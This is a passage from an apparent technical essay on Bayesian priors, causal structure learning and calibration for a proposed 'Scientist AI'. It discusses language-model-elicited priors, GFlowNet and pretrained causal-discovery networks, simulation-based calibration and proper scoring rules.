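Data can overrule a prior if the theories predict different observations. How quickly this happens depends on how many bits of evidence each observation provides. Take the two drug theories, in which either 40% or 70% of patients recover. If the true rate is 70%, the average evidence per patient for the correct theory is

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.6) = 0.265 bits

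About 15 patients therefore make up for a four-bit disadvantage, and about 3,800 make up for a 1,000-bit one. In an experiment in *LLM-BI* (2025), a hand-written prior and a language model's prior gave nearly identical posteriors after 100 data points.

Evidence about rare disasters builds up far more slowly. Suppose one theory puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 per year and another at 1 in 100. A year without a disaster favours the first theory by only 0.013 bits, so it takes about 300 such years to offset a four-bit deficit.

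Even unlimited data can't settle some questions. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) examines treatments when an unmeasured factor, such as how ill the patients were, influences both the treatment and the outcome. If analysts assume a limit on the strength of this influence, unlimited data can only show that the effect lies between two bounds. The prior alone determines how a posterior spreads its probability between them. Javurek and colleagues therefore train their network to estimate the bounds. The Scientist AI could similarly give the range of answers from several reasonable priors, although a range of 0.3 to 0.63 would leave its user with a hard decision.

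A prior's influence can also persist when the data contain the answer. Under the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, this influence fades as data grow, and the posterior approaches a bell curve around the best conventional estimate. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh et al., 2026) shows that PFNs can lack this property when they estimate the effect of a treatment.

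If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, treated patients may die more often even when the drug helps, so an analyst has to adjust for how ill they were. Melnychuk and colleagues drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows from the training prior of each of several PFNs. They compared the true effect of treatment with the simple difference in outcomes between the treated and untreated groups, and the two were usually close. The networks had therefore trained mostly on datasets where adjustment hardly matters, which can bias their answers about real patients.

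The bias may shrink as data grow, but more slowly than the posterior narrows. Suppose the bias shrinks with the fourth root of the number of patients and the width of the posterior with the square root. Going from 100 patients to 10,000 then cuts the bias to about a third and the width to a tenth. The estimate is better, but the true value now lies further outside the posterior's plausible range.

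Melnychuk and colleagues correct this by also estimating each patient's chance of receiving the treatment and using it to adjust the result. This brought the posteriors closer to the conventional answer. But when they checked the conditions the correction needs, a measure of the remaining error started to rise again above about 5,000 training rows, because TabPFN poorly estimated treatment chances that were close to 0 or 1. The correction also requires someone to name the treatment, the outcome and the variables that influence both, which is hard to do for a question about why depositors fled a bank.

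### Asking a language model for the prior

The second candidate uses what a language model has learned from text. In *AutoElicit* (2024), a language model plays the role of a domain expert and supplies the prior for a predictive model. These priors often reduced errors when few labelled examples were available. They also helped on a private dataset of urinary tract infections, which makes it less likely that the model had memorized the answers.

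A vague prior is a weak baseline, however, because statisticians have methods that set a prior's strength from the data. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared language models with the best of these methods. Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite received a description of up to ten variables and gave an expected effect and an uncertainty for each. A statistical model that used these estimates as its prior then learned from a small sample.

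| Prediction error with 20 examples | Best conventional prior | Language model's prior |
|---|---|---|
| California housing, partly synthetic | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 |
| California housing, real | 1.726 | 2.162 |

The New York sales took place after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. The improvement on these sales fell from 5.8% with 20 examples to 2.2% with 50, and was gone by 100. On the real California data, a few extreme test cases caused the poor result, and without them the language model's prior did best. Zou and Liu then used a fixed rule to choose 18 further problems. The language model's prior reduced the error by 1.7–7.4% on six, made little difference on eight, and increased the error by 8.8–57% on four.

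Zou and Liu gave Gemini three problems from physics and economics without the underlying formulas. It got the direction of every real effect right and assigned every irrelevant variable an effect of exactly zero, but misestimated the size of the real effects. This is encouraging for gene regulation, where much of an expert's knowledge is about which regulators to ignore, but less so for physical parameters.

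Some of the error arose because the models tended to give the effect of each variable without accounting for the others, when the regression needed its effect with the others held fixed. For example, houses with more bathrooms cost more partly because they are larger.

The models' stated uncertainty was also unreliable. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, each with a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time, and more reasoning did not consistently help. These models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer current, but in Zou and Liu's tests of newer models, the 95% intervals still contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true effects.

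An overconfident prior can outweigh real evidence. Suppose a model estimates that 18% of people have a condition, with an interval of 14–22%. This prior is as precise as a survey of about 370 people. If a real survey of 100 people then finds 40 cases, the combined estimate is only 23%.

Data can correct some of this. Hobor and colleagues used questions with known answers to widen the intervals, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Zou and Liu used the training examples to determine how much to trust the language model, which cut the harm from a misleading prior to about a quarter of its original size in one test. But both methods need known outcomes, which are scarcest for rare harms.

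Language models can also supply confident priors for parameters that no literature covers. When Süli and colleagues asked about such parameters, including invented names and internal software settings, a single prompt produced confident priors in 11 of 30 cases. Their software includes a check that declines such requests.

Human knowledge can also enter the priors through the prompt. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) acknowledges that the direction of the effects in its priors came partly from the researchers' own instructions. Crediting all of the improvement to the language model may therefore overstate how well the model can replace an expert.

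### Counting the same evidence twice

Asking a language model again does not produce new evidence. Zou and Liu found that errors were correlated at 0.92–0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and models from different companies. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one. If a statistician treats the answers as 20 independent experts, each uncertain by 5 points, the combined uncertainty falls to 5/√20, or 1.1 points, around the same wrong value.

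Double counting also occurs when the language model has already seen the data. Bayes' rule then uses the same likelihood twice:

result ∝ original prior × likelihood × likelihood

In the opening example, the original prior favoured A by 8 to 1, and the data reduced this to 2 to 1. A language model that had read the data would correctly give odds of 2 to 1 for A. If a statistician used those odds as a prior and updated on the same data again, the odds would become 2 to 1 for B, and the probability of harm would rise from 0.3 to 0.5.

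Double counting is a realistic danger with well-known datasets. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) cites strong evidence that language models have memorized Iris and Wine, two standard tables in machine learning. Zou and Liu avoided the problem with their New York sales data, but they did not measure how much double counting would distort a posterior on older data. Müller and colleagues point out that PFNs trained only on synthetic tables avoid the problem completely.

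A Scientist AI would learn from much of the same material as existing language models, so if its prior came from one of them, it would count a large part of its evidence twice. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design avoids this by not starting the Predictor from a pretrained language model. The short-term plan from 2025 does start from one, so its developers would have to work out what evidence the model had already learned from.

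### Inheriting expert priors from the literature

Supporters of the transfer view can reply that expert priors come mostly from earlier evidence. Chemists, for example, learned the bonding rules from experiments and published them. A system that starts with a broad prior and reads the literature could therefore recover the same knowledge in its posterior, without an expert and without counting any evidence twice. The 2026 design records published theories as claims, so the system can treat each one as a hypothesis and weigh it by how well it fits direct observations.

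To weigh papers well as evidence, the system has to estimate how likely each paper would be to appear if its claim were true and if it were false. Suppose five papers support theory B, and each would favour it by 4 to 1 on its own. If they describe independent experiments, together they favour B by 4^5, or about 1,000 to 1. If they all report the same experiment, together they still favour B by only 4 to 1. Records of sources and dates help to distinguish these cases, but many papers do not make clear how much they rely on one another.

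So far, there is little evidence that looking up literature makes a language model's priors more accurate. Süli and colleagues tested their software on 24 parameters from ten fields. Its priors were no more accurate than those from a single prompt, although users could trace each value to a paper. In a small preliminary test, Hobor and colleagues gave models access to web search. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, but that could have been chance. One explanation is that the models had already learned most of what they could find.

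The reply is convincing for chemical bonding rules, which a vast number of measurements support. It is weaker for specialized fields. In the neuroscience task, a language model trained on a large body of published science had not learned something an expert could state in one sentence.

### Testing priors on new measurements

To test whether general priors can replace expert ones, researchers need measurements that no model has had access to. They could choose several dozen narrow models from fields such as crop science, epidemiology and genetics, including some fields with few publications. Experts would record their priors before the new measurements came in. The researchers would add a uniform prior, a language model's prior, one from a system given the relevant papers, and description-length priors in three different programming languages. The same inference software would then make predictions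 from each prior after 0, 5, 20 and 100 measurements.

The early predictions matter most, because after 100 measurements even a poor prior may do little damage. It would be strong evidence for the transfer view if the language model or the system that reads papers matched the experts after five measurements, even in fields with few publications. For description length, researchers should also check how much the answers differ between the three languages. If they still differed widely after 20 measurements, a preference for short theories could not replace an expert on questions with little data.

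A separate experiment could measure double counting. Researchers would train copies of a small language model on the same text, plus zero, one, ten or a hundred articles reporting the results of a single experiment. They would then take a prior from each copy and update it with those same results. Comparing the posteriors with that of the copy trained without the articles would show how much double counting distorts them. The researchers should also give the articles to a system that treats them as claims. Its answer should stay almost the same whether it receives one article or a hundred, because they all report the same experiment.

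## Learning causal structure when the variables are not given

Even with a good prior, a scientist has to work out what causes what. For a table of measured variables, Bayesian methods can do this by giving a probability to every possible causal graph. The Scientist AI would not start with such a table, so it would have to decide which statements to treat as variables, and many of those would describe things nobody has observed.

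### Building a graph one arrow at a time

Two variables allow three graphs without loops: no arrow, X → Y, or Y → X. Three variables allow 25 graphs, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10^18. At a million graphs per second, a computer would need about 130,000 years to score every graph on ten variables.

In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a GFlowNet to sample graphs in proportion to their scores. Their system, DAG-GFlowNet, starts from a graph with no arrows. At each step the network either stops or adds an arrow. A mask blocks any arrow that would close a loop, such as C → A once the graph contains A → B and B → C. Every graph along the way is valid, so the network can stop at any step.

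Suppose the graph with no arrow has a score of 1, and X → Y and Y → X each have a score of 4. A well-trained network stops immediately with probability 1/9. Otherwise it picks each arrow half the time, so each one-arrow graph has a probability of 4/9. The training loss compares a graph with the same graph plus one arrow. This requires only the ratio of their scores, so the normalizer cancels.

With five variables, Deleu and colleagues could score every graph and compare DAG-GFlowNet's estimates with the exact posterior. Across 20 random networks with 100 observations each, its probabilities for single arrows and for longer causal paths closely followed the exact ones. With 20 variables there are about 2 × 10^72 graphs, too many to score, so they could only compare the samples with the graph that had generated the data. In that comparison, DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with Markov chain Monte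 Carlo and other methods.

They also tested DAG-GFlowNet on the immune-cell measurements of Sachs and colleagues. Their accuracy measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a random real arrow above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 853 cells measured without any intervention, DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.541, and none of the six other methods scored above 0.548. On 5,400 measurements that included six interventions, it scored 0.700, though part of this gain may come from the larger dataset.

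An exact calculation on the data with interventions scored 0.816, though it gives probabilities only for single arrows, not for whole graphs. The difference between 0.700 and 0.816 is approximation error, which better training could reduce. The remaining shortfall comes from the data, the model's assumptions or the biologists' reference graph, which may contain errors.

DAG-GFlowNet needs a formula that averages over every possible strength of each arrow, and such formulas exist only for a few simple kinds of model. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, JSP-GFN, which avoids the averaging. JSP-GFN first draws a graph, then draws the numbers that specify how each variable depends on its causes. A computer can score the graph and numbers together directly, even when small neural networks define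 those dependencies. With five variables, JSP-GFN's arrow probabilities had a correlation of 0.998 with the exact ones. Their typical error was 0.018, compared with 0.215 for the best rival method.

A theory in words also becomes easier to score once it states its details, but there are then many more theories to search. With 100 cell measurements, the probability JSP-GFN gave each proposal closely followed the score, but with all 4,200 it did not. If one graph makes each observation 1% more probable than another graph does, the first graph is 2.7 times as probable after 100 observations and about 10^18 times as probable after 4,200. Such extreme ratios are hard for a network to reproduce, and the Scientist AI would learn from far more data than this.

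### When more observations do not help

Even a perfect sampler may be unable to determine the direction of an arrow. Take two causal models in which all the noise is independent and follows a bell curve:

X causes Y: X has variance 1, and Y = 0.6X + noise with variance 0.64

Y causes X: Y has variance 1, and X = 0.6Y + noise with variance 0.64

In both models, X and Y have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. For jointly normal variables, these numbers determine the whole distribution, so any dataset is equally likely under both models. If the models start with equal priors, each keeps a probability of 50% however many observations are made.

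An intervention can distinguish them. Suppose an experimenter sets X to 2. If X causes Y, Y will average 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If Y causes X, Y will still average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When X really is the cause, ten such interventions typically favour the correct model by about 2,000 to 1.

Setting X to 2 has a 60% probability of pushing Y above 1 under one model and a 16% probability under the other. Without the experiment, the posterior predictive probability is the average, 38%. That number correctly reflects the uncertainty about which model is true, but it is wrong whichever one is. Deleu warns that arbitrarily picking one of several equivalent models could lead to unsafe decisions, which is a good reason to keep both.

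Additional variables sometimes reveal the direction of causation. Rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated overall, but on days when the grass is wet, the absence of rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. This pattern appears when two separate causes share an effect, but not when the influence runs in a chain. Even so, the 25 possible causal graphs on three variables fall into only 11 groups that can be distinguished using normally distributed data.

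Assumptions about how causes produce effects can also help identify the direction of causation. In *CDFM*, Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026) restate a theorem that any joint distribution of two variables fits a causal model in either direction if the rules can take any form. Observations favour one direction only if the prior excludes some rules, for example by requiring that noise is added to the effect. They trained a network on pairs of variables that met this requirement. For straight-line relationships with bell-curve noise, it identified the correct direction about half the time, as expected from the theory. When they made the relationship slightly curved, accuracy rose to 97–100%.

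The network learned to use the curve only because every training example had additive noise. If real-world noise is not additive, the same evidence may indicate the wrong causal direction.

### Networks that turn a table into a graph

Both GFlowNet systems train a new network for every dataset. Pretrained models instead train once on many synthetic tables with known graphs, then return a graph for a new table in seconds or less. TabPFN takes the same approach to prediction. AVICI (2022) estimates the probability of every possible arrow at once, while CSIvA (2023) predicts the arrows one after another.

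This difference matters when observation cannot determine an arrow's direction. In the bell-curve example, exactly one of the two arrows exists, and the correct probability for each is 50%. A program that sampled each arrow independently would produce both arrows a quarter of the time and neither arrow another quarter of the time. A list of correct arrow probabilities is therefore not a posterior over graphs, and a system that needs to reason about whole theories would lose information by using the list instead.

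In *DAG-FM*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) avoid loops by building the graph backwards. Their network finds a variable that causes none of the others, chooses its direct causes, removes it from the table and repeats. They prove that unlimited data would identify the correct graph if every causal rule belongs to one of four families, the table includes every common cause, and several other technical conditions hold. They also trained the network on a more general type of rule that the proof does not cover.

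On the immune-cell data, about half of the arrows DAG-FM predicted were in the reference graph, and it found about a third of the arrows in that graph. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the usual summary of these two shares. DAG-FM scored 0.42 on the immune-cell data and 0.62 on measurements from a physical device with known causes, compared with 0.67 on synthetic tables.

CDFM is broader. It trained on tables with up to 100 variables and many types of rules, and 15% of its training batches had hidden causes. On a similar physical device it scored 0.73. When Qiao and colleagues tested it on 95 real pairs of variables, such as measurements from weather stations, it chose the correct causal direction for 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

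Other pretrained networks estimate the effect of a treatment without inferring a causal graph. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) explains that observational data can determine an effect only if all the causal models that fit the data agree on it. To guarantee this, the user usually has to assume that the data include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The paper notes that nobody can test this assumption with the same data.

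### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

Developers of pretrained models usually test them on tables from their own generators. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 causal models and a smaller set of real tables. The table below combines some of its F1 scores with those reported by the developers of CDFM and DAG-FM. The synthetic tests all used 1,000 observations and no interventions. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so only scores within a column are comparable.

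| | CDFM's synthetic test | DAG-FM's synthetic test | CausalArena, synthetic | CausalArena, real tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDFM | 0.58 | – | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| DAG-FM | – | 0.67 | – | – |
| TabCausal | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| FoundCause | – | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

CDFM clearly beats TabCausal on CDFM's own test but loses to it on CausalArena's synthetic models, which come from the team that built TabCausal. FoundCause, from a different team, scores highest on those models, but its score drops to 0.21 on real tables.

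One possible reason is that networks learn patterns specific to the program that generates the data. If the program produces each variable by adding noise to its causes, variance tends to increase from cause to effect. Someone could then recover much of the causal order by sorting the variables by variance, without learning anything about causation. Chen and colleagues rescale every variable during generation to remove this clue, but others may remain.

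Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation. They measured each pretrained model's lead over four conventional methods, first on the types of graphs, rules and noise that its developers had documented using in training, and then on other types. On average the lead was at most 6 percentage points larger on the documented types, and FoundCause's lead was the same on both. Overlap with known training types therefore explains little of the drop on real tables.

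Similarity that these labels do not capture could still explain it. The undocumented types of graph and function are still random and assembled by a program. CausalArena also includes 100 models of everyday processes such as hospital care and city transport, and FoundCause scored 0.63 on those. So meaningful variables did not hurt its performance when a program generated the numbers. But experts drew the graphs for the real tables, and some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in those graphs.

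F1 also doesn't measure whether a model's probabilities are right. A method that outputs one plausible graph can outscore one that correctly reports a 50% chance of each edge direction. So none of these rankings shows which network is closest to a Bayesian posterior.

Gene experiments allow a more direct check on real causes, because biologists can switch off one gene at a time. CausalBench, a benchmark by Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues, uses more than 200,000 measurements of single cells from such experiments. Nobody knows the complete graph of how genes influence each other, so CausalBench tests, among other things, whether switching off a predicted cause changes its predicted effect. In the original comparison, methods that used data from the interventions did no better than methods that used only observational data, although the interventional methods had done better on synthetic data.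 Poor scaling to many genes was a large part of the problem, and entries in a later competition did better.

JSP-GFN gives some reason for optimism. On a smaller set of real data with 61 genes, it predicted new measurements with about a quarter of the error of the better of two Markov chain Monte Carlo methods. But interventions that should in theory settle a question can still be hard to use in practice, even when every variable is named and recorded in the data.

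### Choosing variables from all of language

Without a given table of variables, the search becomes far larger. If 1,000 statements might be relevant to why a bank failed, there are about 3 × 10^23 ways to choose ten of them, and each choice allows 4.2 × 10^18 graphs. In the 2026 design, the Explainer makes this choice.

Some variables have no well-defined effect. Suppose 20% of troubled banks suffer a run without help, a private loan lowers this to 10%, and a public rescue raises it to 40% because it alarms depositors. If half of all help is public, banks that receive help have a 25% chance of a run, so help looks harmful. If only a tenth is public, the chance is 13%, so help looks beneficial. Stith and colleagues list the absence of such hidden versions of a treatment as one of the field's standard assumptions. An experimenter can enforce this in a laboratory by specifying the dose, but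 everyday words often group different actions together.

Many statements also overlap in meaning. "The bank was insolvent" and "the bank owed more than it owned" will agree in nearly every record, so a method that looks for dependence would find a very strong link. But neither causes the other, and no experiment could change one without changing the other.

CausalArena provides some evidence that language models can help avoid such mistakes. Li and colleagues used them, along with human reviewers, to write its causal models of everyday processes. One, of a home during a wildfire, has 20 variables and 26 arrows. It separates the smoke outside the house from the official monitor's reading, and the air indoors from a cheap sensor's reading. An alert depends on the monitor's reading, while the residents' symptoms depend on the air they breathe. The Scientist AI needs the same separation between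 a fact and a report of it.

The writing process included a review that removed duplicate variables and unsupported arrows. In a sample of 20 scenarios, the average quality rating given by a language model rose from 3.80 for the first drafts to 4.48 for the final versions, and most of the gain came from planning the variables before drawing the graph. This suggests that a language model can produce sensible variables when it works in stages, but it is weaker evidence that they are the right variables, because a language model also did the rating and the scenarios had no outcomes to predict.

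Freedom to choose variables also lets a system propose causes that the data leave out. If a table omits how ill the patients were, DAG-FM has to assume no such hidden cause exists. CDFM can mark two variables as sharing a hidden cause, but it cannot name that cause. A system that works in language could propose "the treated patients were sicker" and look for doctors' notes that confirm it. This is one of the best arguments for the transfer view, since adding the missing variable can remove an error that no amount of data in the original columns would correct.

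### A name with no observations behind it

The value of a named hidden cause depends on its name keeping its meaning. In the earlier bank program, 20% of banks hid losses, and a run occurred at 50% of those banks and at 5% of the others. If the meanings were swapped, so that "hid losses" referred to the honest 80%, the program would still predict runs at 14% of banks, so records of runs alone cannot distinguish the two versions. But after a run, the correct version gives a 71% probability that the bank hid losses, and the swapped version gives 29%.

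A few confirmed cases give strong evidence against the swap. Each bank run where a court found that the bank had hidden losses favours the correct meaning by (0.2 × 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.05), or 2.5 to 1. Five such cases favour it by about 98 to 1. Records from other industries should also help, if "hid" has the same meaning throughout the network.

Subtler changes in meaning are harder to detect. Suppose investigators catch half of the banks that hide losses. The network might learn "hid its losses and got caught" instead of "hid its losses". Both are true in every confirmed case and false for every honest bank. They differ only for the banks that were never caught, which have no records to learn from. The network would then estimate that 10% of banks hide losses when 20% do, and a check against court records would not reveal the error.

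Compression favours the simpler meaning of "hid", because most other uses of the word do not need the added condition "and got caught". This is a reason to expect the network to learn the right meaning, but nobody has tested it directly yet. When Bengio conceded that he could not rule out such drift, he suggested evaluations that compare the meaning of these variables with the meaning an ordinary language model assigns them. These would catch a complete swap of meanings. They would be less useful for banks that hid something and were never caught, because an ordinary model learns from the same records and could make the same mistake.

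In the same talk, Bengio argued that with enough data and computing power, the system's confident answers can be trusted. At worst, it would answer "unknown" to a question it could have worked out. He extended this to uncertain events by asking about a range. "The probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false under the Bayesian posterior, so the system can learn to judge such statements. But drift remains a problem, because if the network has learned the wrong meaning of "hid its losses", it can give a correct range for the wrong statement.

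### Causal knowledge from text

Language models can often identify which of two variables causes the other without any measurements. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the variable names from a collection of real pairs later used to test CDFM. GPT-4 chose the correct direction about 97% of the time, compared with 67% for CDFM, which had only the measurements. Anyone who reads the names "altitude" and "temperature" can tell which causes which from background knowledge that the measurements don't contain.

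Memorization may explain some of the 97%, because Kıcıman and colleagues found that the models had memorized part of the dataset. Zhijing Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) by leaving the variables unnamed. They described which variables were related and asked whether a causal claim followed. The 17 language models they tested did little better than chance. Further training helped, but performance fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. Current models reason before they answer and would probably do much better at this kind of logic, as newer models did in the protein experiments.

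Recalling a causal fact is not a flaw in itself, since human experts do it too. If the text reports an experiment, recall may even be the only way to learn the direction of a causal link that observation cannot reveal. But the text may also repeat a belief that nobody tested. For much of the twentieth century, many doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and a language model trained on their writing would probably have done the same. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked ulcers to a bacterium, and Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach.

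A good Bayesian system would have started with a strong prior for stress and changed its answer as the experimental results came in. If a model's 97% accuracy were also its confidence in a familiar causal arrow, its odds would be about 32 to 1. Five interventions on X in the bell-curve example would typically cancel those odds. A system that still gave the familiar answer after 50 such interventions would be reciting text instead of using the results.

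### A simulated world with a secret

Researchers could test whether causal structure learning can work without fixed variables by writing a program that simulates several thousand banks. The program would set which banks hide losses, which of those get caught, and which banks suffer runs. It would then produce letters, audits and news stories about each bank. The researchers would know every hidden fact and could calculate exact probabilities, but the systems being tested would be given only the documents.

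To test for drift, the researchers would ask the system how likely it is that particular banks hid losses, including banks that were never caught. They would train copies of the system on documents that reveal the truth about 5%, 1% or none of these undetected cases. If the copy trained with none gave probabilities close to the exact ones, Bengio's argument that language carries meaning to unobserved variables would hold in the hardest case. If that copy's answers instead matched the probability of getting caught, the system would need direct records of what it is supposed to infer.

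Researchers could use the same program to test whether a system's causal judgements come from data or from text. In some versions a familiar cause would have no effect, and in others all the variables would have invented names. Each system would receive the results of 0, 5, 10 or 50 simulated interventions. A sound system should need a few more interventions to abandon a wrong belief when the names are familiar, and the researchers can calculate how many more from its starting probability. If it needs far more than that, its probabilities do not properly reflect the evidence.

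To test how well the system chooses variables, the researchers should score its predictions about new interventions and ignore whether its graph matches the program's, because different sets of variables can describe the same world equally well. One copy of the system would choose its own variables from the documents, and another would receive a list from an expert who had read the same documents. If the two copies predicted equally well, the need to choose variables would no longer be a strong objection to the transfer view. If the copy with the expert's list did much better, and more training did not close the gap, the domain-structure view would be right that the list of variables is the most valuable part of a narrow causal model.

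## Checking calibration without a simulator

Even a system with well-chosen variables can be overconfident, so its users need to know whether the answers it gives 90% probability are right nine times in ten. Users of a narrow model can check this with its simulator, which can generate as many cases with known answers as they need. Most questions in ordinary language have no simulator, so a general system needs another check.

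### How the check works in a narrow model

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out a procedure that has become standard. An epidemiologist who infers infection rates from outbreaks would use it like this:

1. Draw an infection rate from the prior and treat it as the true rate.
2. Simulate an outbreak with that rate.
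3. Give the inference method only the simulated outbreak, and draw 99 rates from the posterior it returns.
4. Count how many of the 99 are lower than the true rate. This number is the rank of the true rate.
5. Repeat the first four steps 1,000 times and plot the ranks.

If the inference is exact, the true rate and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution, so the true rate is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks and the plot is flat. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true rate ranks near the top or bottom too often and the plot is U-shaped. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a slope means the estimates are systematically too high or too low.

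The same simulations also measure *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Suppose the epidemiologist's 90% intervals contain the true rate in 700 of the 1,000 rounds. With an exact method, the count would be about 900, give or take 10, so chance cannot explain the shortfall. The five lowest and five highest ranks should together hold 100 of the true rates, but they hold 300. If the posteriors are bell curves centred in the right place, they are only 63% as wide as they should be, and the epidemiologist must widen the intervals by a factor of about 1.6.

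A method can pass this test and still be wrong about the world. The earlier drug model, which allows recovery rates of only 40% or 70%, would pass because its simulator produces only drugs with those rates. Talts and colleagues stress that their procedure tests only the computation, and they recommend checking the model's predictions against real data as a separate step.

Real data can reveal a faulty simulator, but correcting for it is harder. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) compared several methods that use real cases with known true parameters to adjust the inference. On a simple artificial task, 1,000 such cases made the ranks nearly uniform. On a wind-tunnel task, the ranks stayed uneven for every method.

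### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

Overconfidence was once widespread in simulation-based inference, which trains networks on simulated runs. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested the common methods on seven simulators, ranging from a queue of customers to colliding black holes, using between about 1,000 and 131,000 simulated runs. Every method produced intervals that were too narrow on at least one simulator. Averaging five networks consistently raised coverage, though not always enough to remove the overconfidence.

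Later work has fixed much of this. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes a technique called balancing. One common method trains a network on pairs of parameters and data to tell matched pairs, in which the data came from that parameter, from shuffled ones. In a perfect network, the average probability of "matched" on the matched pairs and the average on the shuffled pairs add up to 1. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, training penalizes the excess of 0.2. Networks trained this way were usually either close to calibrated or too cautious, although the Two Moons test problem still produced overconfident results. For simulators too slow to run often, Delaunoy also averages over many possible networks, weighted by how well they fit the few runs available.

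Scientists do find overconfidence in their own applications, though Delaunoy notes that most who find it still don't use these fixes. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) reports good coverage for three parameters and overconfidence for a fourth, and *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) found slightly low coverage in 200 simulated cases. Someone who knows which parameter is affected can widen its intervals or train the network for longer.

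Amortized inference makes such checks practical because a trained network can analyse thousands of simulated cases without further training, while many older methods start again for each one. In experiments by Hermans and colleagues, evaluating an amortized method on the common benchmarks took about 200 days of processor time, compared with 2,800 for other methods. A general system would keep this advantage, since it could answer a million test questions with little computation, but finding that many questions with known answers would be difficult.

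### Letting the system simulate its own cases

The Scientist AI could generate some of these questions itself, using its world model as the simulator. These questions would show whether the inference machine is overconfident about the world model's theories. Like the practice problems discussed earlier, though, they could not show whether the world model is missing a theory.

The martingale test described earlier is a similar check for language models that have no separate world model. Like the procedure of Talts and colleagues, it relies on the fact that posteriors, averaged over simulated data, must equal the prior. The martingale test uses the model's own predictions in place of simulated data. Both tests measure only whether a system is internally consistent.

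### Learning from resolved forecasts

Real outcomes are the most direct substitute for a simulator. Researchers collect forecasts and compare them with what happens. To compute *expected calibration error*, a common measure, they sort the forecasts into ten groups by stated probability. If the forecasts in one group average 80% but only 65% of the events happen, that group has a gap of 0.15. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

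A forecaster can have a low calibration error without knowing much. If 28.5% of the events in a test happen, someone who answers 28.5% to every question has a calibration error of zero. Simulation-based calibration has the same weakness. Hermans and colleagues point out that a method can pass it by ignoring the data and always returning the prior.

*Proper scoring rules* avoid this weakness by rewarding forecasts that are both calibrated and informative. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the true probability. Log loss and the *Brier score* are both proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For an event with a true probability of 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while forecasts of 0.1 and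 0.5 both have 0.25.

Developers can use such rules as training rewards. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on another 965. For each question, the model saw only information from before a cutoff date, and the answer became known 7 to 90 days later. The model made eight forecasts per question, and training reinforced those that scored better than the average of the eight. The last row of the table adds a forecaster who knows only how often events in the test happen.

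| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Trained with log loss | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Trained with the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Always answering 28.5% | 0.204 | 0 |

Training on outcomes can matter more than model size. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a 235-billion-parameter model on log loss, Brier score and calibration error.

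The choice of scoring rule matters most for small risks. Suppose the true risk is 1% and a model answers 0.1%. The Brier score penalizes this tenfold error less than a hundredth as much as answering 60% for a fair coin. Log loss penalizes it about 70% as much as the coin error, so it is much better for training a model to distinguish small risks. But Turtel and colleagues counted every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% to keep training stable, so their training did not reward models for distinguishing a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

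### Does calibration carry over to new subjects?

Training on outcomes helps a general system most if the skill carries over to subjects where outcomes are scarce. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q with each answer and used the reward

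reward = c − (q − c)²

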